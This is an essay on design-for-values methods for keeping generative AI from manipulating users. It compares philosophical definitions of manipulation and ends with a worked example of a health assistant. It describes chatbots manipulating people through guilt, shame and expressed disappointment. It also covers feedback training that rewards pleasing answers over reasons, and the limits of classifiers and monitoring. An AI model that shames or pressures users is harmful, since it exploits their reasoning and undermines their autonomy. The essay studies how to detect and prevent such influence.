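# Design Methods for Avoiding Manipulation in Generative AI Systems

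## Design for values and the problem of manipulation

Design for values is a family of methods for bringing moral values into a technology while its designers can still change it. Practitioners start from a value such as privacy or safety and work out what it means for their product. They then translate that into design requirements, which are properties concrete enough for an engineer to build and a tester to check. Some philosophers and computer scientists now want to use these methods to keep generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text, images or speech) from manipulating its users. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk (2024) calls the target value "non-manipulation".

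Designing AI systems to avoid manipulation is difficult because products are often meant to influence people. A good tutoring program sometimes changes a student's mind, and an effective health app gets people to walk more or drink less. Designers therefore have to remove manipulative influence while keeping other kinds, and philosophers still disagree about what makes influence manipulative.

### Value sensitive design and its relatives

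The oldest of these methods is value sensitive design (VSD), which Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed within human–computer interaction. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) dates the work to the 1980s. The group's website, in *About VSD*, dates it to the 1990s, and *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) to the middle of that decade. The founders' date is probably more reliable.

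In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning trace the worry behind VSD to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who argued in the 1950s that computers could help make society more just only if people took control of them. They also cite the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who complained in 1972 that people had begun to ask whether a technology would work instead of whether it was good. VSD also draws on participatory design, which involves the people a system will affect in designing it. VSD extended this approach from the workplace to homes, schools, shops and public life, and from democratic values to moral values of every kind.

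Value sensitive design assumes that technology is not neutral. The features of a device make some actions easy and others hard, and so favour some values over others, although people still decide what to do with the device. Friedman and her colleagues describe three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, a team works out whom the system affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. In the empirical investigation, the team studies people through interviews, surveys, experiments and observation, and checks, among other things, whether they do what they say they do. In the technical investigation, which Klenk and others call a "design stage", the team examines how existing features support or hinder a value, and then builds better ones. Teams repeat these investigations, and a finding in one can overturn a conclusion in another.

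An early project applied this approach to informed consent for cookies, the small files that websites store in a visitor's browser, often to recognise the visitor later. Friedman's team first broke consent down into five parts: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then checked five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer against the list. In 1999 both browsers still accepted every cookie by default, and neither displayed any information about the harm or benefit a cookie might bring. So the team modified a third browser, Mozilla, by adding a sidebar that showed each cookie as it arrived, marked third-party cookies in red, and let users click any entry to manage it. Tests during the project showed that the five criteria were incomplete, because people who face constant requests for consent grow numb and start to accept or refuse by rote, which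 defeats the purpose of asking. The team therefore added a sixth criterion, "minimal distraction".

VSD also requires designers to consider people other than the user. Direct stakeholders interact with a system or its output, and indirect stakeholders are anyone else it affects. Friedman and colleagues give the example of computerised medical records, whose designers often focused on doctors, nurses, hospitals and insurers and gave rather little thought to patients. In another of their projects, researchers put large screens in windowless offices to show a live view of a nearby plaza. The office workers were the direct stakeholders, and the people crossing the plaza were the indirect ones. Because the passers-by did not know they were on display, the researchers surveyed 750 of them and interviewed 30 more about privacy. A chatbot's indirect stakeholders might include a user's partner, who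 never opens the app but is affected by the decisions that result from its use.

Van de Poel uses "design for values" as an umbrella term for value sensitive design (VSD), value-based engineering, ethics-by-design and single-value methods such as privacy-by-design. All of them focus on moral values, address them before problems appear, and attend to them throughout the design process. He also corrects a weakness in VSD's definition of a value as whatever people consider important in life. Some people consider it important to treat others differently because of their race, but that does not make discrimination valuable. Designers therefore have to ask stakeholders what they value and then consider whether there is good reason to pursue it.

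How a team understands a value determines what it builds. Van de Poel illustrates this with privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If privacy means control, the app needs screens where users can choose who sees which data and change those choices later. If privacy means that data should flow only where the norms of a setting allow, for example to a user's doctor but not to their employer, the team must settle those norms in advance and build them into the app. Manipulation has at least as many competing definitions as privacy, and the definition a team chooses likewise determines what it builds.

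Van de Poel acknowledges weaknesses in the approach. Critics object that the values a technology serves depend on how people use it, not on its design. He replies that design still determines which actions are open to the user. The practical gaps seem harder to answer. He finds few good examples of teams that applied the whole method to several values and then systematically evaluated the result. He also says that no good method exists for validating whether a finished design embodies the value its makers intended. If a company announced that its chatbot was non-manipulative by design, outsiders would therefore have no settled way to check.

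### Manipulation among other forms of influence

Everyday manipulation is easy to recognise. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a man who has failed to persuade a woman with reasons and is unwilling to force her. He might make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to withdraw his friendship, or lead her to doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Most people would call each of these manipulative.

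Philosophers usually place manipulative tactics between two better understood forms of influence: rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons and evidence, and coercion, which uses force or threats so strong that the person has no real choice. This is a useful first orientation but a poor test for manipulation, because some innocent influence also falls between the two. In an example Klenk borrows from the philosopher Robert Noggle, a candidate who dresses up for a job interview offers the employer no argument and makes no threat, yet hardly manipulates anyone.

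Manipulation should also be distinguished from deception, which means giving people false beliefs. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) treats deception as a special case of manipulation. Someone can exploit another person's emotions without saying anything untrue, so a chatbot whose every statement is accurate may still manipulate its users. Fact-checking its answers is therefore not enough to rule out manipulation.

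Nudges are a more contested case. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term for subtle, non-coercive influences that someone adds on purpose to help people choose better, as when a cafeteria manager puts the fruit at eye level. Defenders of nudging point out that something has to go at eye level, so a deliberate choice can be no worse than an accidental one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers will inevitably bump into one another, but that does not entitle a man to bump his rival for a job out of the door. This is a good reply to the blanket defence, but it does not show that any particular nudge is manipulative, and philosophers have not agreed on which ones are. The same dispute applies to chatbots, because every answer that lists options must put one of them first.

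Philosophers also disagree about what makes manipulation wrong. Proposed explanations include the harm it does, its effect on a person's autonomy, and the disrespect of operating a person like a device. Most do not consider it absolutely forbidden. A common view is that manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it, as when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is.

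El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done to a person's reasoning when someone exploits its weak points, and it occurs even if the person ends up better off. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from the resulting belief or action. It can occur without process harm, as when a chatbot gives a user sound reasons to eat more healthily and the user then develops an eating disorder. Companies have mostly tried to prevent outcome harm, for instance with rules against content that encourages self-harm. El-Sayed and colleagues want more attention to process, partly because outcomes depend so heavily on the person. Counting calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on telling a manipulative process from an honest one, which they concede is hard in practice, since a fitness coach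 may cite solid evidence while also shaming the client's body.

Software designers encountered manipulation well before chatbots. In *Dark Patterns* (July 2010), the user-experience specialist Harry Brignull proposed that name for interfaces carefully crafted, with a good grasp of psychology, to trick users into doing things they would not otherwise do. His examples included airlines that slipped insurance into customers' baskets and mailing lists that required a long-forgotten password to unsubscribe. He excluded outright scams because he was targeting the conduct of reputable companies. Brignull now prefers the word "deceptive" to avoid the negative associations of "dark", according to *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (2026), but the older term is still used in research and law.

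In chatbots, most of which run on large language models (LLMs), the manipulative pattern is in the language rather than the layout. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that expresses disappointment when a user resists a suggestion. The chatbot uses no pre-ticked box or misleading button, and it can change its emotional appeal over several turns.

### Where a chatbot's behaviour comes from

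Nobody writes a chatbot's replies in advance. Its behaviour takes shape in stages, and people make choices at each of them.

The first stage is pretraining, in which a language model processes an enormous body of human writing and adjusts itself until it can predict, bit by bit, how a text continues. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (Klenk, 2025) contrasts this with early AI, in which human designers supplied explicit rules. A pretrained model learns patterns from the text its developers give it, and in ordinary human writing those patterns will include sales pitches and guilt trips.

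Developers then refine the model, often with human feedback. In the procedure Klenk describes in his 2024 article, people write sample answers for the model to imitate. They also rank answers the model has produced, and developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which scores new answers. Developers then train the original model further to produce answers that score well. It thus learns what its raters reward, including their mistakes, and Klenk notes that people have a questionable record of spotting manipulation. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's international expert assessment, gains in capability come increasingly from such "post-training".

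The system prompt is a set of written instructions that the company running the chatbot places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It can set the chatbot's tone, its role and the subjects it avoids. It is also where a designer can most easily state a value in plain words. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) describes a study in which people said which of thirteen VSD values mattered most to them in system prompts.

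The last element is the product around the model, meaning the chat window, the voice, the memory of earlier conversations and the notifications. Klenk argues in the 2025 chapter that conversational interfaces, apparent memory and speech encourage people to treat the output as if it came from a person, even when they know it does not. A company can change these features without retraining the model.

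Even with four places to act, designers have less control over a language model than Friedman's team had over a browser. Once the programmers had written the code, the browser reliably coloured third-party cookies red. *LLM Use for Mental Health* (2025) explains that programmers can encode a value deterministically in traditional software, whereas a language model represents values as probabilities learned from data. An instruction never to make users feel guilty therefore makes guilt trips less likely but does not rule them out.

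Conversation also makes the result harder to inspect. If a countdown timer on a shopping page is manipulative, an inspector can take a screenshot of it. El-Sayed and colleagues give three reasons why generative AI differs. First, the system can adjust its approach to each reply and switch tactics when one fails. Second, exchanges can run very long, so influence can build up in steps too small to notice. Third, people review hardly any of these conversations because there are far too many. *AI Watchdog* (2026) adds that a chatbot can generate manipulation on the spot and tailor it to the individual, so two users of the same product may encounter quite different tactics.

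### Design, technical and legal controls

Responses to manipulation include design, technical and legal controls. A design control is a decision about what a product should be and do, made with a value in mind, such as having a companion app let users leave without urging them to stay. Technical controls act on the model or its output. El-Sayed and colleagues list tests and monitoring, prompts that ask for non-manipulative text, classifiers (programs that flag manipulative passages), training on human feedback, and interpretability (examining a model's internal workings). Legal controls are duties that a state imposes and can enforce with penalties.

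Developers rarely rely on a single technical safeguard. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes "defence-in-depth", in which companies combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring so that if one fails, the damage is smaller.

The three kinds of control overlap. When a company tells its raters to mark down answers that flatter the user, it makes a design decision and carries it out by technical means. Concepts from design also appear in law. *Deception at Scale* (2025) notes that the California Privacy Rights Act of 2020 defines "dark pattern" and forbids companies to obtain consent by using one. The layout of a consent screen is therefore a legal question in California.

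Law can also affect whether anyone adopts design for values. Klenk acknowledges that his approach assumes people who want to design for non-manipulation. He adds that their motives need not be moral, because regulation can give them a practical reason. They may well need one, given the strong incentive Klenk sees to abandon persuasion for manipulation that works better in fields that reward effective influence, such as marketing and politics.

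## Klenk's proposal for choosing a definition of manipulation

In his 2024 article, Klenk argues that designers cannot write requirements for non-manipulation until they have settled what manipulation is. He uses the example of a language-model health assistant that looks through a user's recent purchases and writes, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." A team that wants to keep manipulation out of its product has to know whether this message is manipulative.

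Klenk compares definitions to searchlights. Designers who think of manipulation as hidden influence will look for things the user cannot see, while those who think of it as social pressure will look for something the user may see. A team with a bad definition will put its effort into the wrong problem. Klenk thinks earlier work on generative AI gave designers too little guidance. For instance, Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 survey of the risks of language models did not clearly separate manipulation from deception.

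### Two standards for a definition

Klenk judges his five candidate definitions of manipulation by two standards. Under what he calls the narrow standard, a definition is good if it picks out every case of manipulation and nothing else, whether or not an engineer can use it. The broad standard also includes the moral and practical effects of adopting a definition, such as how easily a team can apply it or whether it brings harmful products to the attention of regulators. Klenk does not say how much practical considerations should weigh against accuracy, and he doubts that anyone yet has a theory that would settle the question.

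The broad standard comes from conceptual engineering, in which philosophers assess and redesign concepts instead of only describing how people use a word. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023) brought this idea into design for values in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*. In their procedure, a team first works out what purpose a concept currently serves for the people who use it, then considers whether it should serve that purpose or a different one. Finally, the team looks for the version of the concept that best serves the chosen purpose in their setting, which may be the current version, one borrowed from another field or a new one.

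Their example of autonomous weapons shows how much can depend on the choice of definition. Suppose that someone must be responsible for what a weapon does, and that responsibility requires control. The philosopher Robert Sparrow took control to mean that a person can causally influence the outcome, so no one could control a weapon that acts on its own. Johannes Himmelreich proposed that a person controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would occur if they gave the order and would not occur if they didn't. An autonomous weapon could meet that condition, which gives engineers a requirement to design for.

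Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven also consider a social network that should respect its users' freedom. They assume that people call someone free to say that the person stands in a desirable relation to the powerful. If freedom only meant that nobody interferes, a platform that could interfere massively but chooses not to would count as respecting its users' freedom, even though the imbalance of power would remain. They therefore borrow the idea of freedom as non-domination from political philosophy, which holds that a slave with a lenient master is still unfree. The result depends heavily on the function they assign to the concept of freedom at the start, and they admit that they stipulated a plausible function without working it out.

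The same difficulty would arise with manipulation. A definition based on bad intentions looks right if the word is mainly used to blame people, but intentions may matter much less if it is mainly used to tell a product team what to change. Klenk does not carry out this exercise, but it helps explain why some of his candidate definitions seem to work well for one purpose and poorly for another.

### Hidden influence

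The most influential definition treats manipulation as hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum defended it in 2019, defining hidden influence as influence that a person is not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. The definition fits misdirection and gaslighting well, and it separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. A designer would still have to decide what must not be hidden: the aim of the influence, the psychological mechanism, or the way the message was produced. Klenk points out that on the last reading, any influence from generative AI that isn't labelled as AI-generated would be manipulative.

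The test wrongly counts some harmless cases as manipulation. Much ordinary thinking runs on processes that people are not aware of, and influence through them is often legitimate. In an earlier article, *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk mentions a nurse who assists at an operation. The patient does not notice what the nurse does, but the nurse is not manipulating anyone.

The cases it misses are more damaging. An estate agent fills a house with the smell of freshly baked cookies before a viewing, and the buyers know what the agent is doing but fall for it anyway. A company makes a subscription so tiring to cancel that customers give up. Designers call this dark pattern a "roach motel", and its victims often understand how it works.

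Defenders could reply that only the intention behind the influence has to be hidden, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Radim Belohrad. A nagger's real purpose, for example, may be hidden even though the nagging is obvious. One of the cases in Klenk's earlier article counts against this version too. Zaire, an expert in online advertising, starts to see advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows how the targeting works and that the advertisers want her money, yet she begins to wonder whether she should have children after all. If the advertisements manipulate her, manipulation can occur without a hidden method or motive.

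A team that adopted the hiddenness test would try to make influence visible with labels, explanations or warnings. For example, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, an October 2026 paper that describes manipulation as often covert, presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics. Klenk objects that the definition shifts part of the burden from manipulators to their victims. Suppose a car salesman plays on two customers' pride in the same way, and only one notices. Under this definition, he manipulates only the customer who does not notice, so whether manipulation occurred depends on how alert or lucky the customer was. Klenk adds that victims who could have noticed would seem partly at fault, and that politicians would find it easier to educate the public than to restrain companies.

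The car salesman is a strong counterexample. The prediction about politics is a weaker objection because, as Klenk notes, someone who accepts the definition can equally demand that companies hide less. Defenders might also define manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence, so that it depends on the manipulator again. Klenk answers that some of them explicitly reject this version. His answer only concerns what those defenders believe, but the amended definition would still not cover the cookie and subscription cases.

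### Bypassed reason

Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's rational deliberation. If someone prompts a chatbot to guilt-trip people into giving to charity, the chatbot's text appeals to their emotions and bypasses their judgement. A team that adopted this definition would presumably remove emotional appeals and make users stop and think before they act.

Such a product would also lose a lot of useful influence. People accept much of what they hear from credible sources without deliberating, and giving them a reliable answer is not manipulation. Mental shortcuts can be sensible too, such as choosing the option one recognises when recognition correlates with what one is looking for. Klenk also notes that the test misses peer pressure and charm, which do not seem to bypass reason. Someone who gives in to friends may have carefully weighed their disapproval.

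Making the test stricter or looser does not seem to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a strict reading, on which an influence bypasses reason only if it works the way people imagine subliminal advertising works. Guilt trips, nagging and emotional blackmail then no longer count as manipulation, because the target can still deliberate. A looser reading would again count harmless trust in a good source as manipulation. Klenk also considers the test harder to put into operation than hiddenness.

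### A list of criteria

If no single test covers every case, a team might combine several. Kenton and colleagues proposed in 2021 that an AI system manipulates people if it bypasses their rationality, tricks them or puts them under pressure. Philosophers call such a definition disjunctive, because meeting any one of the criteria is enough. Kenton and colleagues reasoned that a broader definition would lead to safer designs, but conceded that theirs might be too broad.

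A list of this kind should miss fewer cases than any single criterion on it, but it also takes on the false positives of each. If the criterion of bypassing reason wrongly counts trust in a good source as manipulation, so does every list that includes it. A team could treat the criteria as typical signs, none of which is sufficient alone. Klenk accepts that this might help but sees other problems. The team would have to specify each time which kind of manipulation it had designed against, because a measure that works for one kind may be useless for another. A disclaimer may counter hidden influence, for instance, but it does little about pressure. Regulators, who tend to treat manipulation as one thing, would also need a different response to each form.

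Klenk doubts that developers could build this definition into a product with a text classifier like those they use for hate speech, because text alone does not show whether it is manipulative. His example is the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which can be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation. Emotional wording is not a reliable sign either, since some manipulation does not use it and many honest appeals do. He argues that classifying the sentence correctly would require knowing where it came from and why, along with facts about the context that are hard to identify and represent.

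The example shows that a single sentence is not enough to identify manipulation, but a long conversation may still contain evidence of it. If a chatbot brought up the same supposed promise every time a user tried to leave, a reviewer who read the whole exchange would have good reason to be suspicious. A classifier could therefore still help find symptoms of manipulation, but if Klenk is right, a low score would not show that a system is free of it.

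### The intention to trick

Under the trickery test, which Klenk takes from the philosopher Robert Noggle, manipulation depends on the influencer's intention rather than on the influence itself. Someone manipulates another person if they intend to make that person violate a norm of belief, desire or emotion, for example by believing something false or wanting something inappropriate. A scammer who poses as a relative in a text message and asks for money clearly meets this definition. Klenk finds this approach more promising than the others so far, especially where people use generative AI for fraud. A team that adopted it would concentrate on bad actors and check what they ask the model to write.

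Klenk describes two kinds of cases that the test misses, but names none that it wrongly includes. One kind comes from A/B testing, in which a company shows different versions of a page to different visitors and compares the results. Some tools then install the winning version automatically. A website owner who uses such a tool may only want higher sales, but the winning version may be a dark pattern. It then affects customers just as it would if someone had intended to trick them, even though nobody did.

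In the other kind of case, the generative system itself is the source of the manipulation. Most people think AI systems have no intentions, and if they have something similar, outsiders cannot easily tell what it is. Such a system would not count as manipulative under a test that requires an intention to trick, however it behaved.

Noggle has since replaced the intention to trick with an intention to induce a mistake, mainly to cover pressure, since a person who yields to nagging may not have been tricked. He develops this approach in the book *Manipulation* (2025), applying it to nudges, advertising and online influence, and returns to it in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026). Klenk, writing before the book appeared, held that his two kinds of case also count against the mistake version. That seems right as long as the theory requires an intention. Without that requirement, the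 theory would cover the A/B test, but it would need another way to exclude honest advice that happens to lead someone into error.

Another option is to keep the requirement of intention but broaden what counts as an intention. *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (Berger, 2026) takes a similar approach to deception. Propositional attitudes are states such as believing or intending something, and a generalised version might apply to machines. Applying this approach to manipulation might help with a system that plans to mislead its users, but probably not with the A/B test, where neither the owner nor the software planned to mislead anyone.

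### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own proposal is to define manipulation by what the manipulator lacks. Klenk's earlier article sets out the definition most exactly. A person M acts manipulatively towards a person S if and only if both of these hold:

- M tries to get S to do, think or feel something (b) by means of some method (m).
- M does not care whether m shows S any reasons that S may have for b.

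He first called this attitude carelessness and later renamed it indifference, because many manipulators plan with great care. The 2024 article also allows for manipulation that does not depend on a manipulator's mental states. An influence is manipulative if it is aimed at some effect and the aim of revealing reasons does not explain why it took the form it did. The aim can be a function, as when a "watch next" feature serves to keep people watching.

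This handles the earlier problem cases. The house smells of cookies because the smell helps sell it. The cancellation page is tiring because that keeps customers paying, and the page that won the A/B test is in use because it sold more. None of these explanations involves the customer's reasons, so all three cases count as manipulative, regardless of whether the customer noticed or anyone meant to trick them.

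To apply the criterion, designers need to know what counts as revealing reasons. An influencer must do more than have good reasons in mind. On Klenk's account, parents who want what is best for a child still act manipulatively if they choose a method only because it gets the child to obey, and so do officials who use a nudge because it works better than an explanation. Revealing reasons does not always require a long argument, since people often have good reasons for reactions they never reflect on. A passenger who shouts a warning gives the driver no time to deliberate but draws attention to an excellent reason to brake.

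Klenk gives the example of a reminder from the meditation app Headspace, which is manipulative if its designers chose it to raise engagement by any means, but not if they chose it to show users that they have reason to meditate. A team that adopted this criterion would have to examine why each feature is there and what goal the system optimises. Klenk concedes that "revealing reasons" needs more detail, and suggests that designers could compare a system's output with what it would have produced if it had been designed to reveal reasons.

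In the blog post *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) adds a harder case from the philosopher Moti Gorin. A politician gives voters rational arguments, but only because she thinks they will win her the election. If something else worked better, she would presumably use that. Klenk counts her as manipulative, although her voters hear only good reasons. By the same logic, two chatbots could give the same accurate, well-argued answer and only one would be manipulating the user. Klenk can soften this conclusion because he defines manipulative action but leaves open what it means to be a victim of manipulation. But that leaves a gap for product teams, whose users will care at least as much about what happened to them as about why a message took the form it did.

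### Whether every chatbot would count as manipulative

An obvious objection to the indifference criterion is that it is too broad. Klenk acknowledges that it would classify many commercial dealings as manipulative, because sellers seldom aim to reveal reasons to buyers. He replies that a manipulative act is not necessarily wrong, and that parents, for example, often manipulate young children permissibly.

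The reply is consistent, but it makes the definition less useful for design. If a lot of manipulation is acceptable, a team that designs for non-manipulation needs another test to decide what to remove. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen (2025) argues against the prevailing view that manipulation is inherently bad, though he agrees that it often is. If he is right, a team that has identified manipulation still has to judge whether it is wrong in that case.

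The objection is more serious for generative AI. In his earlier article, Klenk suspected that machines might be unable to aim at revealing reasons, because most of them could not understand cause and effect, let alone what makes one thing a reason for another. In 2024 he compared generative systems to "bullshitters" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, speakers who are indifferent to the truth. If the comparison holds, every chatbot manipulates whenever it tries to influence someone, and the criterion cannot separate good products from bad ones. Klenk recognises that this result would be unhelpful, and the blog post still lists it as a key challenge.

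His appeal to functions suggests a solution. If a website can have the function of locking customers in without understanding anything, a tutoring program can presumably have the function of showing students reasons without understanding them. Whether it has that function would depend on why its developers, or their training process, favoured one kind of answer over another. A model trained only to predict text may not meet the first condition, because prediction is not an attempt to affect anybody. It could meet that condition once someone trained or used it to affect people.

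This makes one of Klenk's factual claims important, but the claim no longer holds. He wrote in 2024 that applications such as ChatGPT could not yet tune their output to goals other than predicting text, and he treated systems that optimise for influence as a future possibility. This was already hard to reconcile with his account, in the same article, of how developers train models on human rankings. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, noted at about the same time that developers usually fine-tune language models with human feedback.

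Developers now normally train AI systems towards goals such as user approval, which strengthens the case for a definition of manipulation that does not depend on anyone's intentions. It also adds to the worry that such a definition would cover too much. Rewarding answers that people like does not by itself distinguish answers that reveal reasons from those that merely please, so developers would have to build that distinction into what they reward.

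### Tarsney's rival test

The philosopher Christian Tarsney also wants a definition that requires no claims about an AI system's mind, but he focuses on an influence's effects rather than on why it took its form. He argues that AI should be held to stricter standards than people. Societies tolerate mild deception, such as a lawyer's show of confidence in a client, because people expect it and nobody is vastly better at it than everyone else. AI systems could use the same mild techniques on an enormous scale, and perhaps with much greater skill.

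Tarsney defines a statement as manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move a person further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, where she has all the relevant public information and enough time to think it over. She need not reason well or draw the right conclusions. Tarsney keeps the conditions modest so that researchers could roughly recreate them with real people, and so that the standard is the person's own judgement rather than a regulator's view of what is good for her. He does not require manipulation to be hidden, since advertisements can manipulate people who know what is going on. He also sees nothing wrong with bypassing deliberation if a trustworthy system leads people to choices they would endorse on reflection.

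The two definitions often disagree. Gorin's politician manipulates her voters according to Klenk, but not according to Tarsney if they would endorse their votes after studying the matter. A tutor who sincerely tries to explain the reasons for a choice but tends to lead students astray is manipulative for Tarsney but not for Klenk. The health assistant's shaming message is the most awkward case for Tarsney. If the shame leads the user to eat differently and the user would endorse that change, the message isn't manipulative by his definition. Exaggerated health claims would count as deceptive under his parallel test for beliefs, but a message can shame someone without changing any belief for the worse. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, his definition comes close to tracking outcome harm and can overlook process harm.

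Tarsney's test is easier to turn into an experiment. Researchers could compare what people choose without the AI system, what they choose after using it, and what they endorse once they have had enough information and time. But Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of working hours for a single model and calls it unrealistic at scale, particularly since companies can cheaply produce new variants. He instead proposes "defensive systems", AI systems trained to spot misleading statements and add the missing context. He would also require AI-generated content to carry a record of the exact model, the prompt and the unedited output.

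These proposals assume that software can learn more from text than Klenk expects. In support, Tarsney cites 2022 work by Saunders and colleagues, in which language models identified flaws in summaries that people had deliberately written to mislead. The prompt would also supply some of the information about purpose that Klenk thinks a classifier lacks, such as whether someone had asked for a misleading answer, but it would not reveal what the developers had rewarded in training.

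Purposes make the indifference criterion hard to apply as well. Klenk concedes that nobody can observe purposes directly, so designers and regulators would have to find reliable signs of them. He accepts that such difficulties may influence the choice of definition. For now, designers are probably best placed to apply his criterion, because they can record why they chose one message over another.

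## From definition to requirements in a health assistant

A definition of manipulation helps a product team only if someone translates it into properties that engineers can build. Klenk leaves that step to later research, so nobody has written a specification for his health assistant, which responds to a user's purchases with "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." Design for values has a standard tool for writing such a specification.

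### The values hierarchy

The values hierarchy is a design tool that Van de Poel introduced in 2013. Its top level contains values, which are general ideas of what is good. The middle level contains norms, which specify what it means to respect or pursue a value in a particular setting, and the bottom level contains design requirements. *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), the Delft Design for Values Institute's account of one of his lectures, gives the example of housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, and one norm is that a hen should have enough living space. The requirements include at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area.

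Designers can build the hierarchy downward, by adding detail that suits the setting (specification), or upward, by asking what each requirement is for. Van de Poel notes that asking this can uncover values that nobody stated when the product was designed.

Klenk's claim that design for values depends on a "systematic and reliable deduction" of requirements from values is too strong. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, guidance from a European project on farm technology, describes the step between levels as translation rather than deduction, and animal welfare does not logically imply 450 square centimetres instead of 600. Van de Poel's conditions are looser, requiring only that a norm be an appropriate and sufficient response to the value. When someone at his lecture asked whether a designer who cares about animal welfare should be designing battery cages at all,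 he answered that the question matters morally but that his approach does not cover it. One could likewise ask whether an app should be reading people's food orders at all.

The Delft Design for Values Institute also objected that his diagram had no level between the value and the norms for how the team understands the value. For manipulation, most of the disagreement is about how to understand the value.

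### Three specifications for one assistant

Suppose a company sells a language-model assistant that reads users' food orders and helps them eat better. Its team wants to design for non-manipulation and tries three of the definitions of manipulation that Klenk discusses. The requirements in the table are illustrative and are not Klenk's. Another team could reasonably write different ones.

| | Hidden influence | Bypassed reason | Indifference to reasons |
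|---|---|---|---|
| **Norm** | Users can easily notice how the assistant is trying to influence them | The assistant leaves decisions to users' conscious deliberation | The assistant uses a form of influence because it shows users reasons they have |
| **Purchase history** | Every message that draws on past orders mentions this | The assistant raises an order when the user has time to think about it | The assistant raises an order only if it bears on that user's goals or health |
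| **Wording** | Messages meant to change behaviour carry a label naming the aim and the tactic | Messages contain no appeals to shame, fear or pride | Messages give a reason that applies to the user, and any emotional wording draws attention to it |
| **Training and A/B tests** | The company may reward any result that it discloses | The company rewards informed choices, not quick compliance | Healthier orders alone cannot decide which version wins; raters also score how well it shows reasons |
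| **Check before release** | Test users can explain what the assistant wanted and how it tried to get it | Reviewers find no emotional appeals, and test users report weighing their options | Reviewers compare messages with versions written to show reasons, and read the team's record of why it chose each tactic |
| **The shaming message** | Allowed with a label | Blocked | Blocked if the assistant uses shame because it works |

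Under the hidden-influence definition, the team could keep the shaming message if they disclosed how it works. The user can already see that the assistant is shaming her. She may not know that it has read her orders, but a line underneath could tell her this and explain that the message uses guilt to change her diet. The assistant would then meet every requirement in the column and still insult her. Only someone who thinks all manipulation is hidden influence would accept this result, so others would consider disclosure an appropriate but insufficient response to the value.

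The bypassed-reason definition rules out the message, but it also rules out some good ones. If a user with a peanut allergy is about to order a dish containing peanuts, the assistant should alarm her at once, without waiting for a calm moment. The team could add an exception for emergencies, but the obvious justification for it is that the alarm, like a passenger's shouted warning, shows her a reason, which again relies on the indifference criterion.

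The requirements in the indifference column give sensible results for both messages, but many of them apply to the company's conduct rather than the text on the screen. An outsider could not tell, even from complete chat logs, why the company had kept a particular tactic.

IoF2020's example norms for supporting users' autonomy include not manipulating or steering their decisions, and its requirements include always revealing the available options and showing their pros and cons. An assistant could meet these requirements and still violate the norm, for example by listing three healthier dishes with the pros and cons of each and then telling the user to be ashamed of herself.

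A team can sometimes start building before it settles on a definition. Van de Poel borrows the idea of an "overlapping consensus" from the political philosopher John Rawls to argue that people may agree on a set of requirements while disagreeing about the values behind them. Supporters of all three definitions could probably accept an assistant that explains what is wrong with a meal and where it got its information. They would still disagree about labelled shaming, so the team would have to choose a definition to decide whether to allow it.

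### The counterfactual test

To apply the indifference criterion to the shaming message, the team can compare it with a message meant to show reasons to the same user. Klenk suggests this comparison and treats a discrepancy between the two outputs as a sign of indifference.

What the assistant should have written depends on the user. Suppose she has high blood pressure and has asked for help eating less salt. An assistant that aimed to show her reasons might have written, "That soup has more salt than you wanted to eat all day. The rice bowl has about a third as much." The real message mentions neither salt nor blood pressure and suggests no alternative. She could not learn from it why the meal was a poor choice, and the assistant could have sent the same words about almost any dish. The message also judges her character, which the other version did not need to do. Shaming her does not show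 her a reason, so it must be there for another purpose, most likely because shame changes what people order.

Now suppose she is healthy, has set no goals and has ordered a birthday dinner. An assistant that aimed to show her reasons might have sent nothing. In that case, we would be comparing the reproach with sending no message.

The test can produce both false positives and false negatives. A badly made assistant might try to show reasons and fail, so the discrepancy would be a sign of incompetence rather than manipulation. An assistant built only to change users' orders would send the message about salt to anyone who responds well to facts. The two outputs would match, but Klenk's definition would still count the message as manipulative, just as it counts the politician who uses good arguments only because they win votes.

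A team could catch some of the matching cases by inventing two users with the same blood pressure, goals and orders, and telling the assistant that one of them has given in to guilt before. If the assistant shames only that user, the users' reasons for eating less salt cannot explain the difference, because both have the same reasons.

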